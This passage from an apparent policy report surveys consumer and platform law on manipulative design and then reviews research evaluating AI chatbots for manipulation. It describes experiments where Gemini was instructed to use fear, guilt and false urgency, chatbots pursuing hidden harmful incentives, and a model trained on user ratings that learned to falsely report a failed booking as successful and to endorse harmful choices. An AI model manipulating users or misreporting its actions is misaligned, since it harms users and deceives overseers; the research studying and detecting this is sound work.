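The AI Act would probably allow the false countdown, but consumer law prohibits it in the EU and very likely in the United States too. Consumer law is much older than the AI Act and applies whether or not a seller uses AI. Most of it does not require significant harm to each victim, and companies can usually break it without meaning to.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

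Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, using separate tests for deception and unfairness.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC adopted this test in 1983 and later applied it to advertisements disguised as other content (Federal Register, 2016). The FTC considers the overall impression, so a page can be deceptive even if its small print is accurate. Omissions can also be deceptive. The FTC sometimes presumes that an omission creates false beliefs, and sometimes wants evidence of what consumers expected.

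This resembles the version of the awareness test under which influence is hidden when people's ordinary assumptions about it are wrong. The countdown is deceptive because visitors' false belief about the deadline affects whether they subscribe. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone lost money as a result, according to a legal outline from the ANA (2025), a US advertisers' association.

But the deception test covers fewer mistakes than the awareness test. Few visitors to the plain sales page know that software tested it against another version, but that fact is unlikely to matter to anyone deciding whether to subscribe. The chatbot's plea is not deceptive either, unless it leads users to believe something false, such as that the program will suffer when they leave.

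Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair only if it involves a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test is based on harm, but it is narrower than a ban on all harmful influence. An investor who loses money after an honest explanation of the risks could have avoided the loss by declining, but someone who never noticed that a free trial would become a paid subscription may not have had that chance. What people knew and how well they could decide therefore still matter, as evidence of whether they could have avoided the injury.

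The FTC's 1980 unfairness policy also allows a small harm to many people to count as substantial. For the countdown, the FTC could consider the combined $23,400 lost by the additional subscribers who regret signing up, whereas the European Commission reads the AI Act as requiring significant harm to each person. The FTC's policy is less suited to the night-time illness posts because, under it, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a case about the feed would be stronger if it relied on damage to users' health.

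The result can also depend on which benefits count. In 2014 the FTC accused Apple of billing parents for purchases their children made in apps. The FTC's majority weighed the injury against the benefits of the billing practice, not those of the whole app store. By the same reasoning, a company could not defend its use of late-night viewing time by showing that people enjoy the rest of the feed.

The unfairness test became this precise after the FTC alarmed Congress in the 1970s by using its power against practices that it thought violated "public policy". The FTC's 1980 policy made consumer injury the main question, and Congress wrote the test into law in 1994. Lenders had earlier challenged an FTC rule on credit contracts, arguing that the FTC could intervene only if a seller had used deceit or coercion or had withheld important information. The D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court,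 upheld the rule, so a practice can be unfair without being manipulative.

The FTC does not have to prove intent to establish deception or unfairness, and good faith is no defence. A company is therefore as responsible for a misleading page that its software selected as for one that an employee wrote.

### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC's largest case about conversion design concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership. In a complaint filed in June 2023, the FTC alleged that Amazon used dark patterns to enrol people without their consent and then made it needlessly hard to leave. Cancelling took six clicks across four pages, with fifteen options along the way. Amazon employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

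The FTC relied on both the unfairness test and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had violated the act by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled in the first week of the jury trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, add a clear button for declining Prime, and make cancelling easier.

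The FTC estimated that about 35 million customers were affected, so the refunds averaged about $43 each. Hardly any of these customers would have counted as significantly harmed under the AI Act, even if an AI system had designed the pages.

The FTC also alleged that Amazon's managers had slowed or rejected clearer designs because these would have reduced subscriptions. It did not need this evidence to prove a violation, but civil penalties under the 2010 act require actual or implied knowledge. If automated testing had chosen the same pages and nobody had looked at them, Amazon would still have broken the law, but the FTC would have found it harder to obtain the penalty.

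Amazon settled before the jury decided whether its design was unfair. The judge's ruling is a limited precedent on manipulation because it concerned when Amazon disclosed the terms, not how the pages affected people's reasoning.

### The EU's rules for traders and platforms

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law on sales practices, prohibits practices that mislead or pressure consumers. Under its general rule, any other practice is unfair if it falls short of the care expected of a professional and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Material distortion means appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, leading her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. The AI Act uses similar wording but adds a condition of significant harm.

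The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. One is falsely claiming that an offer is available for only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision, which fits the countdown almost exactly. Another is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger unless she buys. This appeals to guilt openly, so influence does not have to be hidden to be unfair under the directive.

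Companies can violate the directive by accident. In a 2015 case, the Hungarian cable company UPC had given a customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period. The Court of Justice held that the error could be a misleading practice even though it was unintentional, affected only one person and cost him very little.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act also prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing, organizing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A recital includes distortion "on purpose or in effect", so a platform can breach the article without intending to, and the article sets no threshold of harm.

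Article 25 does not define manipulation. But the word "otherwise" suggests that deceiving and manipulating people are two ways of impairing their decisions, so the test is mainly whether a design impairs people's reasoning. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for violating Article 25 and other provisions. X sold blue "verified" ticks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts, which made it harder for users to judge whom to trust. The Commission did not have to show that anyone had lost money to an impostor.

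Article 25 covers less than its wording suggests. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it applies only to platforms and excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by EU data protection law. The false countdown therefore falls under the directive, as would most attempts to sell something. A companion chatbot that talks to each user privately is probably not an online platform. Its plea might instead be an aggressive practice under the directive, if the company uses the user's attachment to pressure him.

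### Who is the average consumer?

American and European law normally judge a page by its effect on a hypothetical consumer. In the United States this is a consumer acting reasonably, and in the EU it is an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. These standards protect companies from complaints by people who misread a clear page, and they let regulators act without interviewing thousands of customers.

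In a 2024 case about an Italian lender, Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. When a practice is aimed at a particular group, both legal systems can also consider a typical member of that group. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European federation of consumer organizations, goes further and recommends a new definition that recognizes that all consumers can be vulnerable online.

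Personalization causes a different problem, which the legal scholar Lauren Willis described in *Deception by Design* (2020). Deception law developed when everyone saw the same advertisement. A regulator could look at it, or test it on a sample of consumers, and decide how a reasonable person would understand it. Online, software can show each customer a different page and change it the next day. The regulator may never see the page that misled a particular customer, and the company may not have kept a copy.

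Even a good survey can understate how many visitors a service confuses. Suppose a service has ten sales pages, and each would confuse about 5 percent of a random sample of visitors. If the software has learned which tenth of visitors each page is most likely to confuse, and shows the page only to them, more than 5 percent of the people who see it will be confused.

| | Share of people confused |
|---|---|
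| Any one page, shown to a random sample | About 5 percent |
| The same page, shown to the visitors the software chose | 40 percent |
| The whole site, as visitors actually see it | 40 percent |

American courts have accepted that misleading 10 or 15 percent of consumers can be enough to establish deception. In a survey of random consumers, each of the ten pages would fall below that level, although the site misleads two in five of its visitors.

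The regulator could treat the people who see each page as a separate group. But if the software writes a new page for every visitor, each group has one member, and how its average member would react is just how that person would react. Willis would put more of the burden on companies by expecting them to design fair marketing and test whether it misleads people. This seems reasonable for a conversion optimizer, since the company already tests how many people subscribe and could ask some of them what they thought they were agreeing to.

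### TikTok, Meta and addictive design

Engagement design rarely involves a false statement, and it usually takes users' time rather than their money. The EU's main cases against it rely on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the act. It thought that features such as endless scrolling could push people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta's Instagram and Facebook. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance*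 (2026), which questions the legality of such findings, reports that the Commission thought Meta should turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented".

The Commission's second finding on TikTok's design, on 6 November, closely resembles the invented case of the night-time illness posts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok had identified some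 of the risks itself, but the Commission considered its analysis and safeguards inadequate.

The legal duty is about risk, although the talk of autopilot suggests a concern with bypassed deliberation. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the November finding is that TikTok failed to assess the risks properly, as Article 34 requires, and to reduce them effectively, as Article 35 requires. The Commission does not have to prove that a particular user was unaware of the ranking or reasoned badly because of it, or that TikTok wanted to harm anyone.

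These duties suit engagement optimizers because they apply to the design of the whole system. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, removing individual posts or buttons will do little while the system still optimizes the same score. But "effective" measures are hard to define. A platform that adds a reminder to take a break could reasonably ask how much less scrolling would satisfy the Commission.

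The findings are preliminary, and the companies can examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would close some of these gaps. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keeping the directive's existing rules and adding new ones on dark patterns, addictive design and personalization. The European Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions on it. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed the same autumn, are the first EU legislative texts to include the term "addictive design" in their operative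 provisions.

Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only to platforms. A list would specify dark patterns that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. This flexibility would help against optimizers, which can find new designs faster than legislators can describe them.

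The proposal would also confirm that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The existing directive protects transactional decisions, but the term sounds as if it covers only purchases. The clarification matters for feeds and companion chatbots because a plea that keeps someone talking could then distort a transactional decision even if the user never spends anything. The Commission's impact assessment similarly counts lost time as well as money when it estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year.

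Sibony and colleagues also welcome the recognition that circumstances, and not only age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But the circumstances must be grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A bereavement might qualify, but being tired and worried at one in the morning might not. The impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such advertising omits it.

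Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes several of the new prohibitions but objects that the proposal still leaves too much to users. This is a serious problem for any protection that people have to switch on, because if a feed works by keeping people from stopping to think, many of them will not stop to look for the setting.

### Intent in financial markets

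Consumer law does not depend on intent, but other approaches are possible. Market manipulation usually means giving other traders a false impression of supply, demand or price. In spoofing, for example, a trading program might place large orders to buy, wait for the price to rise, then cancel the orders and sell.

US law on market manipulation focuses on intent. The commodities statute defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. The main securities rule against fraud and manipulation requires an intention to deceive, although most courts also accept recklessness. UK rules on market abuse instead cover behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals. In a 2010 case against the broker Winterflood, decided under earlier rules, the Court of Appeal held that the regulator did not have to prove that the broker's purpose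 was to mislead the market. Criminal charges in the UK still require a guilty state of mind.

If the software learned to spoof because it was scored on profit, and nobody programmed it to, an American authority would have to find someone who intended the result or was reckless about it, whereas a British one could compare the orders with the impression they gave. The American approach protects traders who cancel orders because the market has moved, which can look like spoofing. UK rules protect these traders by allowing them to show that they had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice.

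The British approach is better suited to stopping manipulation by optimizers, but the case for the American one is stronger when the penalty is prison. False deadlines also need less protection than cancelled orders, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to set a false deadline.

### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. He would start with clear cases rather than ban everything that fits his definition of manipulation at once. In these cases, companies trick people out of money or time, for example through hidden fees or subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to end. In earlier work he compared such practices to theft, arguing that they take something from people without their genuine consent.

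A general right not to be manipulated would be vague, as Sunstein has acknowledged. It might also be too broad, because political speeches, charity appeals and courtship work partly on people's emotions. In the United States, a ban on manipulative political speech would almost certainly conflict with the First Amendment.

Starting with specific practices avoids much of this, but then a right not to be manipulated may add little. The FTC and the EU already have rules against hidden terms and obstacles to cancelling, and Gibert would say that these practices violate other rights. Sunstein could answer that a recognized right would help courts deal with tricks that are not on any list of banned practices. It could also let victims sue, which section 5 of the FTC Act does not, although many state consumer laws do.

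A right focused on lost money and time would still leave out some of the cases that worry people most, such as a feed that makes someone fearful without costing him money or lengthening his visits. Extending the right to beliefs and emotions would cover such cases, but would bring back the problems of vagueness and free speech.

### The laws compared

The table lists the main conditions of each law. If a law can be violated in several ways, a condition may apply to only one of them.

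| Law | Awareness | Reasoning | Harm | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | Reasonable consumers are likely to be misled | The point is likely to affect a decision | No actual injury needed | Not needed |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Relevant to whether people could avoid the injury | Relevant to whether people could avoid the injury | Substantial and not outweighed by benefits | Not needed |
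| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Not needed, though misleading people is one route | An informed or free choice is likely to suffer, changing a decision | Not needed | Generally not needed |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Not needed, though deceiving people is one route | Free and informed decisions are distorted or impaired | Not needed | Not needed |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Not needed | Not needed | Systemic risks, including to wellbeing | Not needed |
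| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Not needed, though deceiving people is one route | Manipulation or material distortion is likely | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Needed only for subliminal techniques | Ability to make an informed decision is appreciably impaired | Significant, or reasonably likely to be | Disputed |
| US market manipulation rules | Other traders are misled, or someone tries to mislead them | Not a separate condition | Not needed in cases brought by authorities | Needed, though recklessness is sometimes enough |
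| UK market abuse rules (civil) | False or misleading signals are likely | Not a separate condition | Not needed | Not needed |

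## Evaluations of AI models for manipulation

Developers can test an AI model for manipulation before releasing it, whereas regulators usually judge products that people already use. A test can measure how often the model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) or how often people change their beliefs or behaviour as a result (its efficacy). Propensity measures process harm, and efficacy is a rough proxy for outcome harm.

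### Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, measured both in Gemini 3 Pro. The study had 10,101 participants in nine experiments, one for each combination of three countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and India) and three topics (public policy, finance and health).

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the question might be whether the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had more, or less certain, side effects.

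The researchers then randomly divided participants into three groups of about equal size:

- One group chatted with Gemini, which had instructions to argue for one option and to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Another group chatted with Gemini when it had only the hidden goal of promoting one option. Its instructions did not mention the tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
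- The control group read a set of cards and did not use AI.

The cards also favoured one option, so the control group shows the effect of reading one-sided material rather than a baseline without influence. The chats lasted at least five exchanges.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments. In the health experiments, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

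### Counting tactics

To measure propensity, DeepMind counted uses of eight tactics from a longer list that Seliem El-Sayed and co-authors published in 2024, in the paper that distinguished process harm from outcome harm. DeepMind chose these eight after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, who considered them the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate.

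| Tactic | What counts as using it |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones |
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel that they have acted badly, or would do so by not acting |
| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad qualities to an out-group, or blaming it unfairly |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermining trust in other people, the news or institutions |
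| Doubt in one's perception | Making people question their memory, abilities or grasp of reality |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is highly unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing people to follow the norms of a group |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing people to decide by stressing limited time or supply |

An LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's outputs, then recorded which of the tactics each of Gemini's responses in the policy experiments contained. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of responses when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only a goal. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common.

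If 8.8 percent of responses use these tactics, a larger share of users can encounter them, because a conversation contains several responses. If each response had the same independent chance of using a tactic, about 37 percent of conversations with five responses would include at least one. The true figure may be lower, since a model that uses a tactic once may well use it again in the same conversation.

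These rates depend on the judge's accuracy. DeepMind first tested the judge on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, and it was right 94.8 percent of the time. On a harder set of borderline cases, it matched ordinary raters' labels only 57.3 percent of the time. The raters' labels may partly explain the lower figure. In a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with the judge slightly more than chance would predict, but with the ordinary raters no more than chance.

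Judges could also disagree about how to apply the definitions. The definition for fear requires exaggeration, so the judge has to know how serious the danger is. The definitions for guilt and urgency do not clearly require the guilt to be misplaced or the deadline to be false. If a model argues that cutting a health programme would hurt poor families, a judge could reasonably record an appeal to guilt, even if the argument is accurate and relevant. Noggle raised this difficulty when he denied that any technique is manipulative in itself.

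### Did the tactics change minds?

Talking to Gemini usually changed people's opinions more than reading the cards did, but telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics often made no detectable difference. The table shows what share of the participants who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards changed sides, and what share of all participants committed money.

| | Instructed to use tactics | Given only a goal | Cards |
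|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed sides: finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Changed sides: health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Committed money: public policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Committed money: finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Committed money: health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

DeepMind also recorded whether people who already leaned towards the promoted option became much more convinced, and whether participants signed the petition or asked for advice. That makes four outcomes in each of the three subjects. The two versions of Gemini differed significantly in only three of the 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health. In all three, the version instructed to use the tactics had more effect.

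DeepMind concludes that using more manipulative tactics does not necessarily make a model better at changing minds, and that researchers should measure propensity and efficacy separately. The evidence comes mainly from the public policy experiments, because the judge did not count tactics in the other two subjects. In the policy experiments, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but did not significantly change any of the four outcomes. But each group had only about 500 people who could have changed sides, so the experiments could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

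The health results were unusual because people who talked to the version of Gemini given only a goal were less likely than people who read the cards to become more convinced. Gemini's safety training may have made it cautious about health, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject. The health cards were also particularly persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, so part of the difference between subjects may come from the cards rather than the model.

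Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while US and UK participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. A developer that tests a model on Americans therefore cannot assume that the results apply in India.

Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are correlations, and DeepMind did not correct for the number of correlations it tested. Appeals to fear or guilt may put people off, but Gemini may also have used them when a participant was already resisting. An experiment that randomly assigned a single tactic to each conversation could distinguish these explanations.

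### Why belief change is a weak stand-in for harm

A person may change her mind after talking to a chatbot because she learned something. DeepMind calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the effects of honest arguments. When Gemini was given only a goal, more than 90 percent of its responses on public policy contained none of the eight tactics, yet it changed many more minds than the cards did. Good arguments could explain much of that effect.

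The measure also doesn't account for whether the new belief is better or worse for the person. In the finance experiments, the researchers randomly assigned Gemini to promote either the safe fund or the risky one. A switch from the risky fund to the safe one counted the same as the reverse, although many financial advisers would worry more about a switch to the risky fund. Committing money was not clearly harmful either. American and British participants who staked their extra $1 or £1 could supposedly double it or lose half, which is a sensible bet unless a loss is more than twice as likely as a gain.

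A better measure would record what people actually lost, but ethics rules prevent researchers from deliberately causing serious losses, such as by randomly assigning people to put their savings into a bad fund or take a supplement that makes them ill. DeepMind therefore used invented products and small sums, and treated the results as a sign of what might happen when more is at stake. The experiments could overstate the danger, because people may be easier to persuade when they have only a small bonus to lose. They could also understate it, because a few exchanges with an unfamiliar chatbot are very different from months of advice from one they trust.

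Evidence of real losses would have to come from products that people already use, and companies seldom measure such losses.

### Chatbots with a hidden incentive

DeepMind's count of tactics is closest to the reason test. Other researchers start from the awareness test and study chatbots that hide their goals. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) introduced a classification of manipulation called PUPPET and an experiment based on it. PUPPET classifies an influence by how hidden it is, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether it targets a particular person. It separately classifies whether the influence is good or bad for the user and for society.

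In the experiment, 1,035 participants in the US and the UK each chose an everyday question to ask a chatbot, such as whether mental health apps help people. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, might have a hidden commercial incentive to convince the user that paid apps work better than free methods. Other incentives were to make users dependent on the chatbot, put productivity before wellbeing, collect personal data or influence opinions. Each incentive also had a benevolent version.

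Shen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the chatbot.

| | Harmful hidden incentive | Benevolent hidden incentive | No hidden incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the participant's profile | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 5 |
| Did not use the profile | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 6 |

Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. Across all six versions, ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, up or down. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. In a smaller study of 115 people with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average change was 15.8 points.

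The benevolent versions are useful because they separate hidden influence from harmful influence, as the exercise default does among the invented cases.

Shen and colleagues also tried to predict from the transcripts how much each participant's belief had changed. They applied prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and found almost no relationship between the scores and the size of the change. For example, the correlation between the presence of an unethical persuasion strategy and the size of the change was −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The only significant correlation, 0.14, was for a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness. This agrees with DeepMind's finding that propensity is a poor guide to efficacy.

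Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly. Four models' predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes. But even the most accurate predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points, only slightly better than the 15.7 points from guessing that nobody would change their mind. A developer could perhaps use such predictions to choose which conversations to study with real people, but not as a substitute for those studies.

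### Showing users the tactics

If a hidden influence works because people are unaware of it, exposing it should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this with 488 American adults, who asked a chatbot for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden incentive like those in PUPPET. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

An interface called DISARM pointed out the chatbot's manipulative replies to 238 of the participants. After the third reply, it displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure the chatbot had just used. From then on, a tag appeared under each manipulative reply. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind it. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. The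 other 250 participants used the same chatbot without DISARM.

| | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the harmful belief, before | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Average movement towards it | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |

The interface reduced the movement by 78 percent, a much larger effect than researchers have found from labelling content as AI-generated. This may be because DISARM showed people the chatbot's goal and the words it was using to pursue it, whereas an AI label shows only that an AI produced the text. The experiment tested all the features together, so it does not establish which of them mattered.

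The reduction does not prove that the exposed influence was manipulative, because people may discount anything said by a chatbot that carries a warning, including good advice. Researchers could test this by attaching similar warnings to an honest chatbot and checking whether its arguments lost as much of their effect. If they did, the reduction would reflect general distrust as well as manipulation.

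Knowing about the tactics also did not always make participants resist. Those with DISARM still replied without resistance in about 40 percent of their messages. They disputed the chatbot's statements about six times as often as they challenged its motives. The interface lowered their trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations but their intention to follow its advice by only 0.52. The researchers therefore argue that awareness alone should not count as success, since someone may recognize manipulation and still act on it.

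A more practical difficulty is identifying the tactics from the text of the replies. The DISARM researchers instead had the chatbot plan each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one incentive, and the interface displayed that plan. They had tried using a language model to label the tactics from the text, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two researchers, who agreed only moderately with each other. In the PUPPET project, two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55 percent of the chatbot turns they checked.

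A commercial chatbot that learned from users' ratings to manipulate may have no such plan to display. DISARM is therefore more useful as evidence about what disclosure could do than as a method for finding manipulation in ordinary products.

### DarkBench and Google's threshold

DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, is much cheaper to run because it needs no human participants. It gives a model single prompts and counts how often the replies contain the chatbot equivalent of dark patterns. These include flattery, attempts to keep the user talking, and "sneaking", such as changing the meaning of a text while supposedly only rewording it. It measures only propensity. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* argues that such benchmarks reveal little about whether manipulation succeeds, because that depends on how a person responds.

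Google's safety rules focus on what a model is capable of. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could create a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September of that year. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory and says it bases its tests for that level on experiments like those with Gemini 3 Pro.

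Google assesses a new frontier model before releasing it outside the company for the first time, except in some low-risk cases such as giving access to a few trusted testers. The assessment works roughly as follows:

1. Google runs tests designed to give early warning that a model is approaching the level.
2. It compares the results with an "alert threshold", set low enough to warn it before a later version of the model reaches the level.
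3. If the model passes the alert threshold, experts examine how close it is to the level and Google prepares a response.
4. If the model has reached the level, Google can release it only after deciding that its precautions reduce the remaining risk enough.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the four main risks the framework covers, and Google published early results from the manipulation experiments with that model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assessed harmful manipulation and added a section on independent external testing.

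Experimental results do not translate easily into a capability level of this kind. In finance, the odds that people would become much more convinced of the promoted option were 4.8 times as high with the instructed version of Gemini 3 Pro as with the cards. In health, the model had no detectable effect on this outcome. Neither result is enough to estimate how many people a criminal or a government could harm with the model, because that also depends on how many people would talk to it and what it would ask them to do. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective judgement.

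When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider that other public models are similarly capable and have few precautions. This is reasonable for judging how much danger one more model adds. But it has the same weakness as using a rival's feed as the baseline for harm, because every developer could cite the others' models to justify its own.

### What the methods would find in the five cases

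The table compares the methods, assuming that a developer could adapt each one to feeds and sales pages as well as chatbots.

| Method | Definition it relies on | Cases it would probably miss | Can it run before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's count of tactics | Reason test | Illness posts, exercise default | Yes, even with simulated users |
| DeepMind's measures of belief and behaviour | Harm test, with change standing in for harm | None, but it would also pick out the reminder | Yes, with paid volunteers |
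| PUPPET's hidden incentives | Awareness test, applied mainly to the goal | All of them, since people know each system's goal | Yes, with paid volunteers |
| DISARM's disclosures | Awareness test, applied to the tactic and the goal | Chatbot's plea, and perhaps the illness posts | Yes, if the system's plans are available |
| DarkBench | Mainly the reason test | Illness posts, countdown, exercise default | Yes, automatically |
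| Google's capability level | Harm test, limited to severe harm from misuse | All of them | Yes, and Google normally requires it |

Counting tactics works best when the manipulation is in the words. A judge would probably flag the appeal to guilt in the chatbot's plea and the urgency in the countdown, although the page alone would not show that the deadline was false. It might also flag a truthful reminder that the user's tablets will run out on Friday. The illness posts would pass if each one was accurate, because the problem is how many the user sees and when. The exercise default contains no argument for a judge to assess.

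Measuring changes in behaviour has the opposite weakness. The countdown increases subscriptions, the plea lengthens conversations, the default increases exercise and the reminder increases renewals. A developer who looked only at the size of these effects could not distinguish the reminder from the countdown, and would also have to ask whether people were better off or had reasoned well.

PUPPET's approach checks whether a system's goal differs from the one people assume, and none of the five cases involves such a system. Such a mismatch is a real danger with chatbots, because people who ask for advice may not suspect that the chatbot is trying to sell them something.

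Simulated users make early testing cheaper, but they do not behave quite like real ones. When DeepMind replaced its human participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's responses that contained a tactic rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent when Gemini had instructions to use the tactics, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent when it had only a goal. A developer could still use simulations to compare two versions of a model, as long as it did not treat the rates as forecasts of what customers would experience.

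A test before release also cannot find manipulation that a system learns afterwards. The sales software chose the countdown because of how real visitors responded, and the feed learned from one user's habits at night. Google's framework allows for new assessments when a later version of a model is materially more capable. However, a companion chatbot retrained to prolong conversations might plead with users much more often without becoming more capable.

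## Turning each definition into a training signal

Retraining a chatbot on its users' reactions can teach it to manipulate them, even if it was harmless at release. Whether this happens depends on the training signal, which is the number or judgement used to make some replies more likely and others less likely. The easiest signal to collect is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings.

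### Learning to manipulate for a thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models rated its replies on the users' behalf. Training then made the well-rated replies more likely. There were four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
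|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a personal problem, such as drug use | Supporting what the user already wants to do | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
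| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

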